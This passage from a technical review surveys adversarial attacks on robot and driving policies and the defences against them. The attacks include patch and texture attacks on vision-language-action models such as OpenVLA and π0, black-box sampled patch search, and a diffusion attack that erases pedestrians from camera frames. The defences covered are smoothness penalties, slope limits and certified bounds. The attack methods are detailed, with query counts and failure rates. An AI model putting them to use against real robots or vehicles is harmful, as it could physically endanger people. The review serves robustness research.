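| Picture of a second arm | Yes | 67% | 64% | 70% | 40% |

Wang, Xu and Li also tried adding the defence's detection score to UADA's objective. Patches that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. But the defence assumes the joint sensors are accurate, and those are the readings an attacker changes on the walker. It also can't detect a patch that hides or imitates an object without affecting how the model perceives the robot.

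UADA doesn't apply directly to π0, a newer model that has no bins. π0 uses flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into a sequence of movements, so two runs on the same image can produce different actions unless they start from the same random numbers. An attacker could fix those numbers and maximise the ordinary action difference. Several newer attacks instead change the model's visual features, partly so that a patch computed on one model will work on others. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) suppresses the features of the real arm. In Wang, Xu and Li's tests, it cut π0's success rate on the Spatial tasks from 95% to 12%. The patch from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which also disrupts visual features, only reduced it to 72%.

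### Sampling without access to the model

The attack here most similar to sampled search is DURA, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. One version needs only the robot's predicted actions. At each update, it draws 2,048 candidate patches, pastes each into a batch of images and measures how close the resulting actions come to a target, such as standing still. It then combines all the scores into an estimate of the gradient, rather than keeping only the best candidate. Making one patch takes 100 updates, or 204,800 scored candidates.

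DURA draws its candidate patches from the compressed image space of a diffusion model, so they look like natural pictures. This restriction also makes the search far more effective. On OpenVLA in simulation, DURA's patches raised the average failure rate from 23.5% to 86%. Searching over pixels directly, with the same number of queries, produced a failure rate of only 42.3%, slightly more than the 39.5% caused by an ordinary-looking patch with no optimisation. When Han and colleagues increased the number of candidates per update from 128 to 2,048, DURA's failure rate rose from 49% to 100%, while the pixel search's rate stayed between 40% and 48%.

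The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs only two trials for each update to the texture of a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. It runs the task once with a random pattern of small changes added to the texture and once with the same pattern subtracted, then moves the texture in whichever direction did more harm. The attack targeted π0 and RDT, a diffusion model that controls two arms. With the ball in view, π0's average success rate fell from 75% to 36% on a clean table and from 35% to 2% in cluttered scenes. RDT's fell from 57% to 26% and from 34% to 2%. These comparisons don't include a ball with an ordinary texture, so some of the drop may come from having any unfamiliar object on the table.

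Yang, Liu and colleagues gave the most weight to task failure and less to how far the hand strayed from its usual path, but they also tried each goal alone. On RDT with a clean table, maximising deviation moved the hand off its path by an average of 16% of the distance between the path's ends and cut the success rate by 11 points. Maximising failure moved the hand by only 8% but cut the success rate by 15 points. The pattern was the same for π0 and in cluttered scenes. Both models sample their actions, so some deviation would occur even without an attack.

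### SHIFT removes the pedestrian

All these attacks leave the real scene visible, apart from whatever the patch or ball covers. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that small pixel changes are a weak test because they barely alter what an image shows. In their driving-simulator example, a gradient attack can change every pixel by up to 15 of 255 grey levels. The noise is plainly visible, but the pedestrians remain where they were. A defence that removes the noise can therefore recover the scene, and they think this is why recent diffusion-based defences do so well.

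The SHIFT attack generates a new image with a diffusion model trained to predict the next frame from the four preceding observations and actions. It steers the image towards a low Q(s, π(s′)), the same quantity that the min-Q attack minimises. A second network, trained to reproduce normal images, helps keep the image realistic. SHIFT has no pixel budget and doesn't maximise the change in action.

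One version, SHIFT-O, bases each false image on the true history. It might remove the pedestrians from a crossing and leave the rest of the street unchanged. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false images the policy has already received. It can make a car appear to have passed the crossing when the car is still in front of it.

The next table gives results for *Freeway*, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The policy is deterministic because it always picks the action with the highest estimated value. DP-DQN, a diffusion-based defence, protects it. An undefended policy scores 34.1 without an attack. The first row gives results for an attack that uses gradients to search for a non-optimal action.

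| Attack | Return | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

PA-AD trains its director to lower the return, so its weak result suggests that the main obstacle was the pixel budget rather than the lack of a reward-based objective. Rotation changed the action more often than SHIFT-O did but lowered the player's return less, probably because a critic guided SHIFT-O toward bad actions.

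Sun, Liu and colleagues also compared SHIFT with MAD on Highway, a driving task with continuous actions. Without a defence, MAD cut the return from 23.3 to 2.7, and SHIFT-O cut it to 2.0. When DMBP cleaned the observations, the return was 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under MAD and 4.4 under SHIFT-O. This supports their argument about denoising, but SHIFT differs from MAD both in using a critic and in allowing a wider set of observations. Running the action-difference objective on SHIFT's realistic images would separate the two effects.

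### Which errors a camera test should allow

A norm ball is still useful for measuring how a policy responds to small sensor errors. If every pixel is off by a few grey levels but the pedestrian is clearly visible, the car should still brake. If it doesn't, that is a mistake a smoother policy would fix. If SHIFT removes the pedestrian, however, driving on is the right response to the image the car received. The large action change then shows that the policy uses the image, and the remedy is to check the camera against another sensor or earlier frames.

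The ball also has an exact radius, so two laboratories can use the same budget and, for a small enough network, can try to prove a certificate. The set of realistic images has no such boundary. Sun, Liu and colleagues define it by the distance to images that could really occur, but they can't calculate that distance. They use the second network's reconstruction error instead, so the boundary depends on which network they choose.

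The SHIFT paper also acknowledges that small norm-bounded changes stay faithful to the true scene and consistent with earlier frames, while neither version of SHIFT fully achieves both. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish abruptly between frames, and a single true image is enough to expose SHIFT-I.

Small pixel changes can alter what an image shows. If a pedestrian in dark clothes differs from the night street by less than 15 grey levels, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 15 levels can erase the person from the image.

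The ball is also a poor model of many ordinary camera faults. Tilting a camera by one degree moves every edge in the picture, which can change some pixels from black to white. A small budget excludes such changes, although a tilt is far more likely than a separate, carefully chosen error in each pixel. An engineer could describe such faults with a few numbers, such as tilt angle, brightness and blur, and search over those instead of the pixels. Sampled search would then work well again, as it did on the policy that responded to a single reading.

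## What the attacks measure about smoothness

A policy is smooth if similar observations lead to similar actions. The standard measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L for which

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

holds for every pair of observations x and y. A *local* Lipschitz constant covers only the pairs inside a small region, such as a perturbation ball. A policy may be steep in one posture and nearly flat in another, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that forcing a single constant on all regions can rule out the best solution.

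### What one perturbation proves

Suppose a search on the policy with 17 equal weights finds an error that has a largest component of 0.05 and changes the torque by 0.030. The maximum action difference is then at least 0.030, and the local Lipschitz constant is at least 0.030/0.05, or 0.6. The true values for this policy are 0.085 and 1.7.

The constant of 1.7 applies when we measure the size of an error by its largest component, as most attacks do. With Euclidean length, the same policy's constant is 0.41. Methods that limit a network's slope usually use Euclidean length, so their constants aren't directly comparable with ratios from an attack.

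The error that changes the action most may also not have the largest ratio of action change to error size. If an error of 0.05 changes the torque by 0.1 and an error of 0.001 changes it by 0.02, an action-difference attack keeps the larger error, with a ratio of 2. The smaller error has a ratio of 20 and is much better evidence of steepness. Computing the ratio for every candidate can therefore give a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Comparing the candidates with each other gives more ratios without running the policy again. Fifty candidates and the true observation make 1,275 pairs.

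### Small jumps inside the ball

A small maximum action change over the ball doesn't imply a small Lipschitz constant. For example, a policy might respond only to the torso's height and output a torque of 0.30 if the third decimal of the reading is even and 0.31 if it is odd. No observation error can change the torque by more than 0.01. But readings of 1.2339999 and 1.2340001 differ by 0.0000002 and produce different torques, so the ratio of torque change to reading change is 50,000. Closer pairs on either side of 1.234 give higher ratios without limit, so the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant.

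Something similar happens without any jumps. The fine ripple that misled the gradient search made the equal-weight policy up to 11 times as steep, raising its Lipschitz constant from 1.7 to 18.7. But it increased the maximum action difference by at most 4%, so dividing that maximum by the budget would give an estimate of less than 1.8 for the constant.

If a policy has Lipschitz constant L, an observation error of size ε can change the action by at most Lε. For the rippled policy, this upper bound is 18.7 × 0.05, or about 0.94, which is more than ten times the true maximum change.

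Which measure is more useful depends on the fault. For one bad reading within the sensor's tolerance, the maximum action change over the ball is the relevant measure. For vibration, rapid small jumps in the action matter more, since tiny fluctuations in the readings can make a motor switch rapidly between two torques. A tester can look for these jumps by repeating the attack with much smaller budgets. If the ratio of action change to budget rises sharply as the budget shrinks, the policy has fine structure that was not visible with the larger ball.

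### Carrying intervals through a network

The simplest way to compute a certificate is to carry a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Here is a network with two readings, height h and speed v, two hidden units and one motor:

z₁ = h + v  and  z₂ = h − v

a = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂)

If h is 0.4 and v is 0.3, the hidden values are 0.7 and 0.1, and the action is 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

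1. The height lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the speed between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. Therefore z₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and z₂ between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. Replacing negative values with zero leaves the first range unchanged and turns the second into 0 to 0.3.
4. The action is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and at most 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

This proves that no error in the ball can move the action from 0.6 by more than 0.4. The action actually ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, so the largest change is 0.2. The certified bound is valid but twice as large as necessary, because it allows for an action of 0.2, which would require the height to be 0.3 in z₁ and 0.5 in z₂ at the same time.

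Tighter methods keep track of how the hidden values depend on the readings. Between −0.1 and 0.3, the function max(0, z₂) lies above the line z₂ and below the line 0.75z₂ + 0.075. Substituting these lines gives

0.25h + 1.75v − 0.075 ≤ a ≤ 2v

The action must then lie between 0.35 and 0.8, which reduces the certified change to 0.25. Splitting the ball at a height of 0.4 and running the interval calculation on each part also helps, reducing the certified change from 0.4 to 0.3. But halving the range of every reading splits the ball into 131,072 boxes for the walker and 2¹¹¹ for Ant.

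### The certificates from 2020

Zhang and colleagues computed such bounds for the DDPG policies they had attacked. The table gives the Euclidean bounds, averaged over 50 episodes, for the undefended policies and for those trained with SA-DDPG and convex relaxation. The last row is the distance between the two most extreme actions the robot can take.

| | Ant | Hopper | InvertedPendulum | Reacher | Walker2D |
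|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Undefended DDPG | 3.972 | 2.612 | 0.992 | 1.491 | 2.484 |
| SA-DDPG | 0.181 | 0.050 | 0.787 | 0.202 | 0.169 |
| Largest possible | 5.66 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.90 |

For the undefended robots, the certified bound on the action change is between 50% and 75% of the largest possible change, so it rules out very little. SA-DDPG reduced the bound by a factor of 52 on Hopper and 22 on Ant, but only by about a fifth on the pendulum.

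Zhang and colleagues computed the row for the defended policies with interval propagation and the row for the undefended ones with CROWN, a much tighter relaxation. The looser bounds from interval propagation should have put SA-DDPG at a disadvantage, so its improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of the comparison. The large numbers for undefended DDPG are harder to interpret. The policies may be very sensitive, or even CROWN's bounds may be loose on networks that weren't trained to keep bounds tight.

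The bounds also seem to measure the full width of the certified range of actions, rather than the distance from the true action to the farthest end of that range. The pendulum has one motor, and its published bound equals the full width of that motor's range. On the small network above, this convention would give 0.7 instead of 0.4. The bounds are still valid, but the largest change from the true action could be as little as half the number in the table. The figures are also averages, so a policy could have a much larger bound in a few states.

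### Between the search and the certificate

A search gives a lower bound on the true maximum change in action, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If an attack on the small network tries a height of 0.45 and a speed of 0.22, the action falls from 0.6 to 0.44, a change of 0.16. The true maximum therefore lies between 0.16 and the certified 0.25. A bracket this narrow means that the search came close to the true maximum and the certificate is nearly tight. If the search found only 0.05 on the undefended hopper, the bracket would run from 0.05 to 2.612, and we wouldn't know whether the policy was smooth.

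Even if we knew the exact maximum change in action, we couldn't infer how much return the robot could lose. The hopper has the tightest certificate in the table, but Robust Sarsa removed 60% of its return. The pendulum kept a perfect score under every attack, even though its certificate is the loosest among the defended robots.

Bounding the loss would require following every permitted action through the robot's physics, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work. The loss is easier to bound in games with a short list of moves. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified that no perturbation of up to 1/255 would change any of the defended policy's moves in the tested episodes. The score in those episodes therefore couldn't change either, but the result doesn't cover other starting positions. If even 20 steps had each allowed two possible moves, an exhaustive check would have needed about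 a million simulated games.

### Certifying the return itself

Another approach certifies the total reward instead of individual actions. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy acts. The noise partly hides the adversary's error, because a slightly shifted observation plus noise looks much like the original plus noise.

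Suppose the noisy policy reaches a given score with probability p when there is no attack. The noise has a spread of σ, and B is the adversary's budget for the whole episode, measured as the Euclidean length of all its errors together. Under attack, the probability of reaching the score is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 95% and B equals σ, the guaranteed probability is 74%. The bound holds even if the adversary adapts to everything that has happened so far. It doesn't require any particular action to stay the same, so a Pong player may make harmless mistakes while the ball is far from the paddle.

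On Pong and Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average score of the noisy policies was higher than the score undefended policies achieved under attack.

However, the budget covers all steps together, so it allows much less error than it seems to. On the walker, an error of 0.05 in all 17 readings has a Euclidean length of 0.21 for one step and 6.5 over 1,000 steps. With noise of spread 0.2, the formula guarantees 74% for a total budget of 0.2, which the adversary would use up in about one step. For a budget of 6.5, the guarantee is practically zero. The certificate also covers only the policy with added noise, and the noise may lower the return.

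Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this kind of guarantee to people who care about bad episodes as well as the average. They replace the expected return with

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the return and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average return minus a penalty for variance. Suppose one policy always earns 80 points, while another earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 90, but with β at −0.02 its value is only 75, so the steady policy is better.

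Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially at large budgets, but too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious and lowered the bounds. These certificates also use added noise and a budget for the whole episode. They don't cover errors measured by their largest component, so applying them to the usual box again requires converting its budget into a much larger total.

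### Training with the attack's objective

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, developed a method called SR²L at about the same time as SA-DDPG. Its penalty for a deterministic policy is much like SA-DDPG's, but it squares the action difference:

λ × average of max ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shen and colleagues estimate the maximum by taking ten gradient steps from a random error. They describe the penalty as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity, but it would be almost zero for the policy with jumps of 0.01.

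Their main aim was faster learning. A large network can represent many erratic policies, and they reasoned that excluding these would make a good policy easier to find. The smoothed policies also lost reward more slowly than ordinary ones under observation errors in Swimmer and HalfCheetah. However, this was a weak test because the adversarial errors maximised the same quantity that training had penalised, as MAD does against SA-DDPG.

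### Limiting the network's slope

Other methods limit the slope directly. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each of the network's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, measured in Euclidean distance.

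Without the division, multiplying the matrices' largest singular values still gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the small network above, both matrices have a largest singular value of √2, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The furthest corner of the ball is 0.14 from the true observation, so the action can change by at most 0.28. This bound is tighter than the one from the interval calculation and slightly looser than the one from the calculation with straight lines.

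A slope limit of 1 would restrict the walker's action difference to 0.21 at a budget of 0.05. For Ant, with 111 readings and a budget of 0.2, the same limit allows a change of 2.1, more than a third of the largest possible change. A slope limit that seems strict when measured in Euclidean length can therefore permit large changes in action when an adversary may alter many readings at once.

Gradient penalties are easier to add to existing training but don't guarantee anything. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, penalises the squared length of

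∇ₛ log π(a|s)

which measures how quickly the probability of an action changes with the observation. For a Gaussian policy with the same spread σ for every motor, the penalty averages to the sum of all the squared slopes divided by σ². If training can also adjust σ, it can reduce the penalty by making the actions more random, without making the average action any smoother.

A gradient penalty also covers only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of each sampled observation. The policy that switches between 0.30 and 0.31 has a slope of zero at almost every reading, so its penalty would be zero even though it has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) found that a gradient penalty left one double-pendulum controller jittering under observation noise, which they attribute to the tiny region the penalty covers.

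The method smooths the policy over a region whose size depends on how far the robot's state moves in one time step. An earlier version, L2C2, had hardly any effect, partly because it gave more weight to nearby observations but almost never sampled any. It measured distance by the largest component, and the largest of 17 uniformly sampled components averages 94% of its limit. The new version corrects the weights and prioritizes the states where the action changes most, instead of treating all states equally.

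### Evidence from robots and grids

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their method on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, after training the policies in simulation. In ten trials with a fixed series of speed commands, the robot moved its joints more gently and used less energy with the smoothed policy than with the ordinary one, and it followed the commands about as accurately. In a video demonstration, they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, and the robot fell with the ordinary policy but kept walking with the smoothed one. They did not attack the robot's sensors in any of these tests.

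According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on slope-limited humanoid controllers also aimed mainly to prevent oscillation and typically applied the same limit in every direction. This gives some reason to expect that such controllers resist ordinary sensor noise, but it is weak evidence that they resist errors chosen by an attacker.

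Ahmed (2026) tested deliberately chosen observation errors in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. Four simulated agents shared one policy and had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid, and each saw only the squares around it. With accurate observations, 95.8% of agents reached their goals, compared with 2.5% in the worst attack setting, which had a budget of 0.2 on inputs between 0 and 1. One agent's wrong move can block another, so a few changed actions may stop the whole team.

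Ahmed's first defence trained the policy on attacked observations and penalised both the largest action change found by a gradient search and the change under random errors. This raised the success rate in the worst setting to 59.2%. Adding a penalty for actions that change under Gaussian noise raised it to 77.5%. With both defences, the success rate without an attack stayed within about a percentage point of the original.

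The improvement can't all be due to smoothness, because the first defence also chose its final policy by testing candidates under attack. The noise-based penalty added an average of 2.4 percentage points across the 21 attack settings, much less than it added in the worst case.

Penalising sensitivity to input noise doesn't always help. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) studies policies that generate a short sequence of movements with a diffusion model. Its method, DP-AG, adjusts the network's internal description of the scene during training as the diffusion model refines the movements, and keeps predictions from the adjusted description similar to those from the original. The paper compares DP-AG with two penalties on how much the network's output changes when Gaussian noise is added to the observation. The task is to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and the score is the share of the target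 covered.

| Training | Score from images | Score from keypoints | Smoothness from images | Smoothness from keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.87 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Noise penalty, squared error | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noise penalty, cosine similarity | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| DP-AG | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Neither noise penalty clearly improved on the ordinary policy. DP-AG also did better on a real robot arm, raising the success rate from 65% to 90% for pushing sweets and from 0% to 85% for inserting a peg.

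The smoothness columns measure how steadily the arm moves over time, not how sensitive the policy is to observation errors. A policy can move an arm smoothly when its camera works and still change its action sharply in response to a small error in the image. These experiments didn't include an observation attack, so they don't show whether DP-AG would resist one.

### When the best controller switches abruptly

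A good policy for a robot isn't always smooth, although Shen and colleagues argue that it should be because robots obey smooth physical laws. One counterexample is a cart at rest, 4 metres from its target, that can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared and must stop at the target as soon as possible.

The fastest policy accelerates fully for 2 seconds and then brakes fully for 2 seconds. It starts braking once the measured remaining distance is no more than v²/2, where v is the measured speed. At the switching point, an error of a millimetre can change the action from 1 to −1, so the action difference is the largest possible and the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Yet the policy is optimal, and a modest error has little effect on the result. If the distance reading is always wrong by 1 centimetre, the cart stops 1 centimetre from the target.

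A smooth alternative policy sets the acceleration to 0.25 times the remaining distance minus the speed. Errors of 0.01 in both readings change this action by at most 0.0125, so an action-difference attack would find almost no change. But with this policy the cart takes about 16 seconds to come within a centimetre of the target. A steeper policy that switches from acceleration to braking over a few centimetres would take little more than 4 seconds, so how much smoothness slows the cart depends on how strict the smoothness limit is.

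Smoothing also lowered return in real training. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that stronger smoothing made the simulated Ant's movements steadier but reduced its return, because the task rewards speed. The 2020 smoothness penalty reduced SAC's return on HalfCheetah by 42% when there was no attack.

### Smoother policies that earned more

In other cases smoothing raised the return with accurate sensors. Besides the gains for Ant and Walker2D under SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues found a large improvement on Humanoid with PPO, where the ordinary policy earned 5,271 points and the two smoothed versions earned 6,624 and 6,401. They trained each version at least 15 times, and the smoothed policies did consistently better, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

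Shen and colleagues reported higher average rewards on all four robots they tested with TRPO: Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. They tuned the penalty strength and ball size on these tasks but left the other settings at their defaults, so the smoothed policies got more tuning than the ordinary ones. Under slight observation noise, Kobayashi and Yamanaka's method increased the return in five of six combinations of task and training algorithm, the exception being one of the two hoppers.

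These gains are consistent with the cart example. The cart's policy was already optimal, so a strict smoothness limit could only slow it down. A trained network is rarely optimal, and many of its abrupt changes may be errors left over from training. Removing those errors can improve performance by more than the smoothness limit reduces it, particularly on a robot like Humanoid that is hard to train.

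An action-difference attack can't distinguish a useful switch from a training error, because both produce a large change in action. The direct check is to train the policy with several strengths of smoothing and compare the returns. Kobayashi and Yamanaka propose training a single policy that takes the smoothing strength as an input, so that the robot could use a different amount for each task.
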